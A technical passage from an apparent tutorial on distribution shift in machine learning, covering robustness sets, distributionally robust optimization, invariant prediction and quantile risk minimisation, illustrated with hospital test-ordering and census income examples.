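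The comparison over time gave a different result from the comparisons between places. Only 13% of the loss in New York between 2010 and 2017 came from conditional shift, which is somewhat surprising because the Affordable Care Act changed the rules for public insurance during that period. The documentation for *WhyShift*, the accompanying software, lists two large drops over time in California, both mainly from covariate shift. These cases suggest that differences between places are a poor guide to how one place will change over the next few years. They are too few, and their data too similar, to establish that shifts over time are mostly covariate shifts.

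In the testbed, training methods designed for robustness also did no better overall than ordinary training, and their rankings changed from one shift to the next. These methods include distributionally robust optimization, which minimises the loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set around the training data. Ensembles of decision trees, a standard choice for tabular data, were competitive in six of the seven settings. But they lost about as much accuracy as other methods between source and target, so their advantage probably came from fitting the source better. A separate comparison, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), also found that no method consistently beat ordinary baselines.

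In a further analysis of 10,000 robustly trained models, Namkoong found that the type of model mattered much more than the choice of set. The worst-case distributions also did not resemble the real targets. When the researchers trained tree models on one of these distributions, accuracy in the real states fell substantially. Robust methods improved noticeably when the researchers used some target data to choose the settings, which suggests that the methods had lacked information about the actual shift.

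### California to Puerto Rico

The income program shows how useful such information can be. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained it on the records of 20,000 Californians. Its predictions were correct for 81.7% of people in California but only 71.4% in Puerto Rico. Most of this 10.3-point drop came from conditional shift.

To find out where the relation had changed, they trained one model on each place, using the shared distribution, and looked for the people on whom the two models disagreed most. They then used a small decision tree to describe this group in readable rules. The group was largely college-educated people in fields such as management, business, finance, law and education.

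These jobs usually depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish, so the researchers guessed that language was the missing variable. Their dataset left it out, but the original census survey had recorded it, so they added a feature, "ENG", for how well a person speaks English. Accuracy was then 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico, a fall of only 2.1 points. All 22 algorithms improved in Puerto Rico, so the missing variable mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

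Liu, Wang and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis, and say only that language may be one cause of the shift. Another explanation is that "ENG" partly acts as a marker for Puerto Rico. In California, people who speak little English tend to earn less. A program that learned this would predict lower incomes in Puerto Rico, and would often be right because wages there are generally lower. The feature would then improve accuracy even if language had little effect on Puerto Rican incomes, but it would stop helping if Puerto Rican wages rose.

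The same feature made no significant difference in South Dakota, where the California program had lost 9.9 points. There is no reason to expect one additional variable to help everywhere, because the unrecorded cause that matters depends on the target. When the researchers added 250 labelled records from Puerto Rico instead of another feature, records from the group with the strongest disagreement helped more than randomly chosen ones.

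All of this required outcomes from Puerto Rico, so it was a diagnosis rather than a forecast. But somebody who knew both places could have identified language as a possible factor in advance by asking what affects income, differs between the two places and is missing from the data.

### What a system that adapts well must have learned

Finding the right variables by hand is laborious, but even a highly capable system needs causal knowledge to adapt to a wide enough range of shifts. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that makes good decisions under all of those shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment.

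In this setting, the environment is a causal graph. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a score. If it always makes the best possible decision, an observer who sees what it does under each shift can work out every part of the graph that affects the score, including the probabilities. If the agent has a small regret, the observer can recover an approximate model, which may lack weak arrows and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find decisions with low regret.

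In the proof, an observer infers probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its prediction. Suppose an agent has to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 and scores 1 for a right answer. It has learned from training that a fraction *p* of people do, but the observer doesn't know *p*. The observer tells the agent that a random share α of people have lost their entire income. The fraction above $50,000 is now (1 − α)*p*, so the agent should switch to predicting "under" when this falls below one half. If it switches at α = 0.25, then 0.75*p* = 0.5, and *p* must be about 67%. The observer can recover the rest of the model by applying such changes to other variables.

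The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The agent must do well under interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables it cannot see, and under random mixtures of them. The interventions are "local", which means that they change a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value.
- The best decision must depend on the distribution. Otherwise the agent could always do the same thing.
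- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its score. This is true of most predictions, but not of a robot that moves objects around.
- The observer must know how the score works.

The result also has exceptions where causes cancel out exactly, but these are a vanishingly small share of possible environments. Richens and Everitt assume the agent is told which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because adapting to an unknown shift is at least as hard as adapting to a known one.

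Later work relaxed some of these conditions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proved a similar result for agents that can pursue many multi-step goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required low regret only on average, not in every case. He also covered agents that act partly at random, and showed that agents that see only part of their environment need a memory that tracks relevant differences.

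One objection is that the argument is close to circular. Doing well under every intervention is nearly what it means to understand causes, so the premise may already contain most of the conclusion. The result is still informative because the agent's decisions reveal relations between variables that it never observes, even though those decisions concern only its own score. A more practical objection is that no real system meets the premise. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its tasks never test. *Math for AI safety* (2026) adds that the theorem does not establish how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally, and that the procedure for extracting it needs unlimited exact answers.

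A system could learn the causal relations the theorem requires from its data, without anyone writing down a causal graph. But ordinary records often do not contain enough information for this. For example, records might show how often each symptom accompanies each disease. The same frequencies could arise whether the disease caused the symptom or the symptom caused the disease, and the two possibilities call for different responses to a shift. Richens and Everitt conclude that a method that adapts to both covariate and label shifts has to solve this problem, whether or not its designers intended it to. The missing information could come from experiments, from data collected under changed conditions, or from an expert who knows which one causes the other.

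The developer's own list can also be much shorter than the theorem might suggest. A system that must handle five plausible changes does not need a complete model of its environment, and Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer shifts to require less causal knowledge. But their interventions leave out some changes that belong on the list, such as new variables and changes in how people or records are selected, which they say do not fit naturally into their framework.

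The theorem also does not imply that a program should use only the causes of the outcome as inputs. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) tested that idea on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data. Programs that used all available inputs were more accurate in new settings than programs restricted to likely causes. The researchers do not think this contradicts causal theory, because the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data. When important causes are missing from the data, an input that is not a cause can partly stand in for them, and removing it loses that information. The causal graph is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure and which changes to ask about than for deciding which inputs to remove.

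## Testing a system against a set of possible shifts

Once a developer has a list of possible changes, the next step is to turn it into a robustness set, the collection of future distributions that the system should be able to handle. The system's worst-case risk is its highest risk under any distribution in that set:

worst-case risk = maximum of E_Q[loss] over every distribution Q in the set

Here E_Q[loss] is the average loss under Q. If the worst-case risk is acceptable, the risk is acceptable in every future in the set. This guarantee does not cover futures outside the set, so most of the work is deciding which futures to include.

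The hospital example shows what each choice leads to. The program raises an alarm for every patient with a test order, and its error rate goes from 20% under the old policy to 55% under the new one. A program that never raised an alarm would be wrong about only 10% of patients but would miss every sick one. A real hospital would therefore give missed diagnoses more weight, but this example counts all errors equally to keep the arithmetic simple.

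### Every distribution within a distance

Distributionally robust optimization usually starts from the training distribution P and includes every distribution Q whose distance from P is at most r. It then looks for the program f with the lowest worst-case risk:

choose f to minimise max { E_Q[loss of f] : D(Q, P) ≤ r }

D measures the distance between distributions, and r is the radius. A developer who already has a program can skip the minimisation and calculate only the maximum.

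One simple choice for D is the total variation distance. In the hospital example, this is the smallest share of patients who would have to change category to turn one distribution into the other. The new policy moves 10 sick and 360 healthy patients per 1,000 from "no test" to "test ordered", so the distance between the old and new distributions is 0.37.

If the developer chooses a radius of 0.30, the set leaves out the policy change that will happen but includes a future in which 300 of the healthy, untested patients are instead sick and untested. In that future, 40% of patients are sick, and doctors test 20% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. No hospital would work like this, yet the program's error there is 50%, the worst case in the set. Raising the radius to 0.37 adds the real policy change, along with even stranger futures.

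However, a distance measures how much has changed, regardless of which mechanism changed. Thams and colleagues give an extreme example. If a program is 80% accurate and the set includes every group that makes up 20% of the data, the worst-case error is 100%, because one such group consists entirely of the program's mistakes. This is true of any program with 80% accuracy, so the developer learns nothing new from the result.

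Other distances have different weaknesses. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, point out that sets based on the popular Kullback–Leibler divergence exclude any input that had zero probability in training. A future in which the laboratory's new machine prints C and D is therefore outside the set at any radius. The Wasserstein distance allows new inputs because it measures how far cases have to move, but the exact worst case is hard to compute for neural networks, and Wen and Yang note that the usual approximations let in many invalid distributions.

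A developer could also assume that a small share ε of future cases might be anything at all. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, show that the worst-case risk is then

(1 − ε) × ordinary risk + ε × worst possible single loss.

If the program predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, and the loss is the squared error, a single loss can be arbitrarily large. The worst-case risk is then infinite for every program, even if ε is one in a million. Chen and colleagues avoid this by learning a region that contains most of the data. They allow arbitrary cases only inside that region, and separately limit how much the cases outside it contribute to the risk.

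The choice of radius always involves a trade-off. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, proved an upper limit on a robustly trained program's excess loss, meaning how much worse it does in the target than the best available program:

excess loss ≤ L × (distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the set) + C(r) + a remainder that does not depend on r

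L limits how fast the loss can change as cases change, and C(r) is a penalty for caution that grows with the radius. Enlarging the set reduces the first term until the set contains the target, after which a larger radius only increases the penalty. For ordinary training, the first term contains the full distance from source to target, but there is no penalty. Because the formula gives an upper limit, it explains the trade-off but does not identify the best radius for a particular problem.

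Li and colleagues also studied robust satisficing, in which the developer chooses an acceptable loss instead of a radius. The method limits how quickly the loss rises above that level as the distribution moves away from the source. They found that distributionally robust optimization is better when the developer knows the size of a shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can be better when the direction is known and the developer has badly underestimated the size. In a simulated inventory problem with rising demand, robust satisficing cost less when the increase was much larger than planned and early orders were cheap. This advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and it reversed when the planner had overestimated the increase.

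Even without a shift, the radius has to allow for sampling error in the training data. According to *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025), the Wasserstein radius needed for this shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of records and d the number of variables. With 10 variables, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data. The paper proposes using a causal graph to build a tighter set.

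### Mixtures of known groups

A developer with data from several environments can build the set from them and avoid choosing a radius. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, describe the standard version, called Group DRO. The set contains every mixture

Q = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + q_G P_G,

where each P is the distribution of one group and the weights q are non-negative and add up to 1. The risk of a mixture is the weighted average of the groups' risks, so no mixture can be riskier than the worst group. If the developer has records from one hospital with the old testing policy and one with the new, the alarm program's errors are 20% and 55%, and its worst-case error is 55%.

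This worst case is believable because it has already happened somewhere. But the set leaves out any hospital more extreme than those on record, such as one that tests 90% of healthy patients and would give false alarms to 81% of all its patients. Konti and colleagues extend the set by drawing a Wasserstein ball around each group and including all mixtures of the distributions inside the balls. This allows for change within each hospital, but the developer again has to choose radii.

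*Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs each plausible distribution of inputs with each plausible way of labelling them. For example, three hospitals and two definitions of sepsis give six "worlds", some of which nobody has observed. The worst case is again one of these worlds, so a developer can describe it in ordinary words.

They also found that the inputs and the labels interact. In a simulation where two labellers used different cut-offs, the researchers moved the inputs by a constant amount. The combined shift grew sharply when the inputs moved into the region between the cut-offs. Similarly, two definitions of sepsis may seem interchangeable at a hospital with few borderline patients but disagree often at a hospital with many.

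### Changing one named mechanism

The policy change in the hospital example affects only how doctors order tests, so a natural approach is to let that mechanism vary and keep everything else fixed. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, the developer names the variables whose distribution may change and those whose distribution must stay the same. Within those limits, the method finds the subgroup of a chosen size on which the model performs worst. For a real diagnostic model and a subgroup of 60% of patients, the worst subgroup had a very different age distribution from the full data when all the inputs could vary, but the same age distribution when only test orders could vary.

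The size of the subgroup is still a crude control. In the hospital example, a subgroup in which doctors tested 60% of the healthy members can include at most a third of patients. But the worst subgroup of that size is one in which doctors tested 60% of the healthy members and only 40% of the sick ones. The developer cannot add the condition that sick patients remain more likely than healthy ones to get a test.

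Thams and colleagues give the developer this control by describing the change with a few adjustable numbers. The result is a parametric robustness set. The developer first names the mechanism that may change, here P(test ordered | disease).

The second step is to write the mechanism in log-odds and add a shift. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0, higher probabilities become positive and lower ones negative. For the hospital's change of policy (with rounded figures):

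| Patients | Old rate | Old log-odds | Shift | New log-odds | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 80% | 1.39 | +0.81 | 2.20 | 90% |
| Healthy | 20% | −1.39 | +1.79 | 0.41 | 60% |

A shift in log-odds can never push a probability below 0% or above 100%. It also works better than a shift in percentage points across both rare and common events. Adding 10 percentage points to a probability of 60% is a modest change, but adding 10 points to 0.01% makes the event a thousand times as likely. A log-odds shift of 0.41 raises 60% to 69%, but raises 0.01% only to about 0.015%.

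The third step is to estimate the loss by reweighting existing records. Each record's weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one:

| Patients | Number per 1,000, old policy | Weight | Number after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, test ordered | 80 | 90/80 = 1.125 | 90 |
| Healthy, test ordered | 180 | 60/20 = 3 | 540 |
| Sick, no test | 20 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 10 |
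| Healthy, no test | 720 | 40/80 = 0.5 | 360 |

The program's errors are in the second and third rows and total 550, which is the correct figure for the new policy. The developer obtained this figure without any records from that policy.

The last step is to limit the size of the shift and search for the worst case within that limit. Thams and colleagues measure size as the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, which for the policy change is √(0.81² + 1.79²) ≈ 1.97. If the developer sets the limit at 2, the worst case is a shift of about +1.99 for the healthy and −0.17 for the sick. Doctors then test 65% of the healthy and 77% of the sick, and the program's error is 60.5%. This error is somewhat worse than under the real policy change, and a hospital could plausibly test patients at these rates.

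Without a limit, the search ends with doctors testing every healthy patient and no sick ones, which makes the alarm program wrong about everybody. This result is useless because no hospital would order tests this way, and because any program that treats a test order as a sign of disease would do terribly. The developer could not use it to tell a fragile program from a fairly sturdy one.

With only two shifts, a computer can try every combination. With dozens, an exact search is generally infeasible, so Thams and colleagues approximate the loss with a quadratic curve. They calculate the curve from the existing data, using how the loss varies with the mechanism. For the hospital it is

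error ≈ 0.200 + 0.144h + 0.043h² − 0.016s + 0.005s²,

where h is the shift for healthy patients and s the shift for sick ones. For the real policy change this gives 59%, compared with a true value of 55%. Within the limit of 2, the curve leads to almost the same worst case as the exact search, but it puts the error there at 66% instead of 60.5%. A developer can therefore use the curve to find a bad shift, then reweight the data to measure how bad it is.

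The limits should come from people who know the hospital. Thams and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which half of the patients are sick, doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy, and a program is 75% accurate. With no limits, the worst case is that doctors test only the healthy, and accuracy falls to 16%. The imagined experts reject this, so the developer limits how differently the policy can change for the two groups. The worst case is then that nobody is tested and accuracy is 50%, which the experts also doubt. In the third round, the developer requires testing to rise or fall for everyone together and lets the overall rate drop by at most 20 percentage points. The worst-case accuracy is then 69%.

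This process makes the assumptions easy to discuss, but it could be misused. Each round raised the score, so a developer who wanted a good result would have a reason to keep rejecting shifts as implausible. The process would be safer if the experts judged each shift before seeing the accuracy and the developer recorded every rejected shift.

### The experiment with faces

Thams and colleagues tested the method on a program that classifies gender from pictures of faces. They chose the task because earlier research had used it to study bias, and they do not endorse the task itself. They used computer-generated faces so they could produce new pictures under any shift and check their estimates against the truth. The pictures varied in attributes such as age, baldness, glasses and lipstick. They let the frequencies of eight attributes change, which required 31 log-odds shifts, and limited the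 combined size of the shifts to 2.

They repeated the search with 100 samples of 1,000 pictures. On average, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.4% under the worst shift that the quadratic method found. Searching with reweighted data took 2.14 seconds instead of 0.01 and found milder shifts, with an average accuracy of 88.9%. In one typical case, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. The program evidently relied on these associations. All 400 random shifts of the same size reduced accuracy less.

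A drop of 3.8 points is fairly small, but so was the shift. A combined size of 2, spread evenly over 31 numbers, would raise a probability of 50% to only 59%. The same limit allowed a much larger change in the hospital example, where there were only two numbers. A developer therefore can't judge how large a shift a limit allows without converting it back into ordinary rates.

Larger limits did more damage and made the estimates less reliable:

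| Search method and limit | True accuracy | Quadratic estimate | Reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic search, limit 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Quadratic search, limit 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% |
| Quadratic search, limit 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% |
| Reweighted search, limit 10 | 59.6% | – | 13.0% |

In the last row, the search found the most damaging shift but greatly overestimated its effect. Thams and colleagues suggest that the search favoured shifts for which the estimate was especially noisy, so noise inflated the estimated damage. Reweighting worked well when the quadratic method chose the shift. This is good evidence for using one method to search and the other to measure, although it comes from a single task with artificial pictures.

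### Changes that reweighting cannot reach

Reweighting changes how often things occur in the data, but it cannot add things the data lacks. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* gives the example of using emergency department records to predict performance in an intensive care unit. Some events occur only in intensive care, so no weighting of the emergency records can include them.

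When only a few existing records resemble a large part of the expected future data, a reweighted estimate depends heavily on those few and becomes unreliable. Thams and colleagues give a simple example in which a variable follows a bell curve and its average shifts. To estimate the new average by reweighting as precisely as if there were no shift, a developer needs about 13 times as many records for a shift of one standard deviation, and about 300,000 times as many for a shift of three.

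The method also works only if the developer has recorded the attribute that changes. In the experiment with faces, it could make baldness more common, but it could not show what would happen if a new camera made every picture darker.

Some changes alter the records themselves. If a survey team rewords a question, the same person may answer differently. Justin, Aghaei and colleagues build a set of such changes in *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2023). They give each possible change to an answer a weight, limit the total weight, and train a small decision tree to do well under the worst changes within that limit. When they knew what kind of shift to expect, this raised worst-case accuracy by up to 12.48% and average accuracy by up to 4.85%, compared with a tree that ignored the shift. They report similar gains when the settings were somewhat wrong.

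Wen and Yang use a generative model, a program that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. They search for altered versions of the generator whose output makes the main program perform badly, while limiting how far that output differs from the original data. This can produce inputs that were not in the training set, and in their tests on time series and images it worked better than earlier methods of this kind. But because the generator has learned only from the old data, it cannot learn that code C means "sick", though it may produce an unusual X-ray.

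### Relying only on what stays the same

A developer can also try to make a change irrelevant instead of limiting it. In invariant prediction, the program uses only relations that should hold however much the named mechanisms change, which is equivalent to choosing a parametric set with no limit. In the hospital example, this program ignores test orders and reports 10% for everyone.

We can calculate how much accuracy this caution loses. The table shows the average squared difference between the program's estimate and the truth (1 for sick, 0 for healthy), so lower numbers are better.

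| Program | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old policy: 31% with an order, 2.7% without | 0.075 | 0.104 |
| Invariant: 10% for everyone | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Compromise: 14% with an order, 2.7% without | 0.082 | 0.087 |

The invariant program, which ignores the orders, does better than the original after the change and worse before it. If these two policies were the only possibilities, the invariant program would do better on average only when the new policy was more than about 52% likely. The compromise beats the invariant program under both policies, and Group DRO would also produce the compromise from these two groups. This supports Thams and colleagues' view that invariant prediction is too cautious when the change is limited. But if doctors began ordering tests at random for half of all patients, the compromise would score 0.094 and the invariant program would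 still score 0.090.

Invariant prediction has also performed poorly on real data. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) compared methods on tabular data about topics such as income, food stamps and hospital readmission. Boosted decision trees that used every input were 85.2% accurate in familiar settings and 77.0% in new ones. With only the inputs that were most clearly causes of the outcome, they were 81.2% and 69.9% accurate. Restricting the inputs lowered accuracy in both cases and increased the drop from familiar to new settings, which invariance is supposed to reduce.

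Neural networks reached 73.3% in new settings with ordinary training and 64.9% with invariant risk minimization. The researchers averaged over five random choices of settings, which may have disadvantaged invariant risk minimization, but the result agrees with the earlier finding that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones on such data.

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable affects both the inputs and the outcome. Suppose that within each of several hospitals, patients who receive more of a treatment recover more often. The hospitals with the sickest patients give everyone more treatment, but fewer of their patients recover. If nobody records how sick the patients were, the combined data can make the treatment look harmful. In a simulation with this structure, a model trained in the ordinary way learned the relation with the wrong sign, and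 they saw similar behaviour from invariant risk minimization and Group DRO.

When such a hidden variable changes between environments, it can alter P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all at once. The relation that stays stable includes the hidden variable, which is missing from the program's data. Reddy and colleagues therefore argue that programs should learn a separate relation for each environment. In their simulation, giving the program summary statistics about the environment, such as the average and spread of the inputs, restored the correct direction of the relation. Adding a proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden one, improved the predictions further.

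The simulation is convincing, but the general argument is weaker. In the paper's main formula, a program's useful information equals the information the inputs give about the outcome within environments, minus the information the program doesn't use. The derivation relies on two inequalities that can both hold only if they are equalities, so the formula covers fewer cases than the paper suggests. As evidence that hidden confounding is common, the paper reports that all four parts of the distribution change in eight real datasets. Other causes can produce the same pattern, and some of the measurements are doubtful. Seven of the eight estimates of conditional shift are between 1.88 and 2.13, although a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information.

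The practical advice is still useful. In the hospital example, the developer could add the overall share of patients with test orders as an input. Trained on records from both kinds of hospital, the program could learn that an order means 31% where the share is 26%, and 14% where the share is 63%. But a share of 63% can have other causes, and Reddy and colleagues accept that no finite list of proxies removes this kind of ambiguity.

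The two approaches are fairly close, because once the testing policy is an input, the relation between the inputs and the disease is invariant across the two hospitals. The disagreement is about whether developers can usually record enough for a useful invariant relation to exist. Reddy and colleagues are probably right to doubt this for tabular data, where important inputs are so often missing.

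### Choosing a set

The choice depends mainly on what the developer knows about the change, and each kind of set has its own signs of a bad choice:

| Kind of set | When to use it | Signs of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | The likely size of the shift is known, but not its cause | Nobody can describe a believable event that would produce the worst case, or all programs score about equally badly |
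| Mixtures of known groups | Past environments cover the likely range | One small or badly recorded group decides the result, or a new environment is worse than every old one |
| Parametric shift | Experts can name the mechanism and limit its change | The real loss exceeds the worst case although the named mechanism stayed within its limits |
| Changed records | Forms, questions or instruments may change | The permitted changes do not match those seen when the same people answer both versions |
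| Invariant prediction | The mechanism could change almost without limit | Performance still varies between environments, or a program with all the inputs does better in each of them |
| Environment-specific relations | Training data cover many environments, and inputs can identify them | Performance is good in known environments but erratic in new ones |

When experts can name a mechanism, a parametric set is usually the best starting point, because they can check its worst case against what they know. The next section covers how to choose its limits from past data. The developer can also check the set against known groups, such as individual hospitals. If the system performs worse at a real hospital than in the parametric worst case, the set has probably left out a mechanism or limited one too tightly.

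Some of these signs appear only after release, and a good score can hide them until then. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst-case figure creates false confidence if the set of shifts omits an important one. In the hospital example, a developer who tested every plausible ordering policy would still not have learned how a new laboratory machine affects the system.

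## Estimating the size of future shifts from past ones

A robustness set needs limits, but experts who can name a change often cannot predict its size. Records from several past environments can help them estimate it. If testing rates have varied only slightly between hospitals so far, the rate at the next hospital will probably be similar. This inference requires that there are enough past environments to show the usual range and that the future resembles them.

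### A distribution over environments

One way to make this idea precise is to treat environments as random draws. For example, each patient is drawn from a hospital's distribution, and each hospital is drawn from a distribution over hospitals. A program f has a risk R_e(f) in each environment e, and these risks also form a distribution.

A developer who picks the program with the lowest average risk may get one that fails badly in a few environments. Picking the program with the lowest worst-case risk avoids this, but can give up a lot of accuracy to guard against an environment that almost never occurs. Quantile risk minimisation, the method of Eastwood and colleagues described earlier, covers the ground in between. For a probability α that the developer chooses, it looks for the program with the smallest t for which

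Pr(R_e(f) ≤ t) ≥ α.

The probability is over randomly drawn environments, and t is the α-quantile of the program's risk (the 90% quantile if α = 0.9). With α = 1, the method minimises the worst-case risk across environments that have a nonzero probability of occurring. With α = 0.5, it minimises the median risk, which leads to the same choice as minimising the average if the median and average are equal for every program.

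The simplest curve to fit to the risks in past environments is a bell curve, for which

α-quantile = average risk + z × standard deviation of the risks.

Here z is 0 at α = 0.5, 1.28 at α = 0.9 and 2.33 at α = 0.99, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. A high α therefore favours programs whose risk is similar across environments. Eastwood and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, the method converges to the best program among those with equal risk in every environment as α approaches 1. If the relations are also linear and the environments differ enough, that program relies only on the causes of the outcome.

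### Two programs at ten hospitals

Suppose a developer has tested two programs at ten hospitals, with these error rates in per cent, sorted from best to worst:

- Program A: 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 30
- Program B: 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12

| Criterion | Program A | Program B | Better program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.5% | 10.1% | A |
| Median (α = 0.5) | 6% | 10% | A |
| α = 0.9, counting hospitals | 8% | 11% | A |
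| α = 0.9, fitted bell curve | 18.3% | 11.4% | B |
| Worst hospital | 30% | 12% | B |

The two rows for α = 0.9 use the same data but give different winners. Nine of the ten hospitals have an error of 8% or less with program A, so A is better by counting. With the bell curve, the single 30% error increases the estimated spread of A's errors, which raises the estimate to 18.3%. A is better by counting at every α up to 0.9, but B is better with the bell curve at every α above about 0.6, so between those values the result depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

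The bell curve fits A's errors poorly, but counting gives no information about hospitals worse than the worst one on record. The developer would learn more by finding out what happened at the tenth hospital. If it was the first to install a laboratory machine that the others have ordered, 30% is a reasonable forecast for all of them, but if someone there mislabelled a column of data, the developer can ignore the figure.

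Ten environments also provide little information about rare ones. If the program fails at one hospital in twenty, there is a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance that ten randomly chosen hospitals include none where it fails. The developer would need 59 hospitals for a 95% chance of including at least one. Finding one such hospital among the ten is not much more informative, because a standard 95% confidence interval for their true share runs from 0.3% to 45%. Even if nothing changes, an eleventh hospital has about a one in eleven chance of being worse than all of the first ten.

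More patients per hospital do not solve this problem. The main theorem in Eastwood and colleagues separates two errors in the estimated quantile. The error in the risk shrinks as each environment supplies more examples, but the error in α shrinks only as the number of environments grows. With ten hospitals and a million patients in each, the developer would know the ten risks almost exactly but could still mistake a risk level that holds in 80% of hospitals for one that holds in 90%.

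Developers can also use past environments to choose the limits of a parametric set. Suppose five hospitals test 15%, 20%, 20%, 25% and 35% of their healthy patients. In log-odds, these rates have an average of −1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.42. A limit two standard deviations above the average would include rates up to 40%. The new policy in the hospital example, which tests 60%, is about four standard deviations above the average. No reasonable limit based on these five hospitals would include it, so the developer would have to hear about the policy from someone at the hospital.

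### How well quantile risk minimisation works

Eastwood and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated problem with 1,000 environments and a known distribution over them. Training with a given α produced the lowest risk at the matching quantile, as intended. The estimated quantiles were less accurate when there were fewer environments.

The most informative real test used photographs from camera traps, which are cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. Each camera is an environment. They trained programs to recognise 182 species on 243 cameras, and measured the risk on 48 others:

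| Training method | Average risk | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training with α = 0.9 gave the lowest 90% quantile, and training with α = 0.99 gave the lowest risk on the worst camera. The method also had a lower average risk than ordinary training, which is surprising because ordinary training minimizes average risk. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may be an unrepresentative sample or harder than the training cameras. If they are harder, the two sets do not come from the same distribution, and α is no longer the probability that the risk stays below the estimated level.

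A second test used molecules, with 44,930 small groups for training and 43,793 for testing. Ordinary training had the lowest average risk (0.051, compared with 0.053 for α = 0.99), but its risk on the worst group was 16.04, compared with 7.16 for α = 0.99. The groups contained fewer than four molecules on average, so a couple of very bad predictions could account for the worst result. At the 90% quantile, the risks were much closer, at 0.13 for ordinary training and 0.11 for α = 0.99.

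On five of the DomainBed collections, the method classified 64.1% of images correctly, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training and 64.6% for the best alternative. These collections have only four or six environments each, too few to compare quantiles.

Quantile risk minimisation did much better on the coloured digits. In this version, the program has to tell low digits from high ones. Colour indicates the right class 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. Shape indicates the right class 75% of the time in all three. A program trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and scored 27.9%. Quantile risk minimisation scored 71.4% after a period of ordinary training, and 53.4% without it.

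The method worked because a very high α made it discard any feature whose usefulness varied, and in this task such a feature was the only thing that changed. Its success does not support the idea of learning a distribution over environments, because nobody who had seen only 80% and 90% would expect 10% next.

### Using inputs to predict the shift in outcomes

A developer preparing for a particular new hospital can often get its patients' inputs before any outcomes. The usual approach is to reweight old records to match the new inputs, which assumes covariate shift. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) tested this assumption with replication projects, in which many sites repeat the same experiment, so predictions made from one site can be checked against the outcomes at another.

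One analysis covered 680 studies of 25 hypotheses across 65 sites. It adjusted the result at one site for differences in the participants' recorded characteristics (covariate shift), then compared it with the result at another site. The adjustment did not explain the differences between sites. Intervals that allowed only for sampling error and covariate shift contained the other site's result much less often than they should have, so the relation between characteristics and outcomes must also have changed.

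Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler measured covariate and conditional shifts in standardised units, which account for how much each quantity normally varies. In these units, the conditional shift was often no larger than the covariate shift, but this pattern did not appear with unstandardised measures. A researcher can therefore measure the shift in the inputs and use it as an approximate upper limit for the conditional shift, which has not yet been observed. Prediction intervals based on this limit were reliable without being excessively wide.

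They explain the pattern with a random-shift model. It divides all combinations of inputs and outcome into *m* small cells that are equally common in the first setting. To produce the second setting, it multiplies each cell's frequency by an independent random weight W with an average of 1, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%. For example, one cell might contain older patients with a test order who turn out to be healthy, and the new hospital might happen to have 20% more of them. Because the cells include the outcome, both P(X) and P(Y|X) change.

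Now take any quantity, such as a patient's age or the program's loss, and compare its average in the two samples. With many cells and large samples, the difference approximately follows a bell curve around zero, with

variance of the difference = (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + δ²) × variance of the quantity between patients,

where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes and δ² is the variance of W divided by *m*. The first two terms are ordinary sampling error, and δ² is the strength of the shift. Since δ² is the same for every quantity, a developer can estimate it from the inputs and apply it to the loss.

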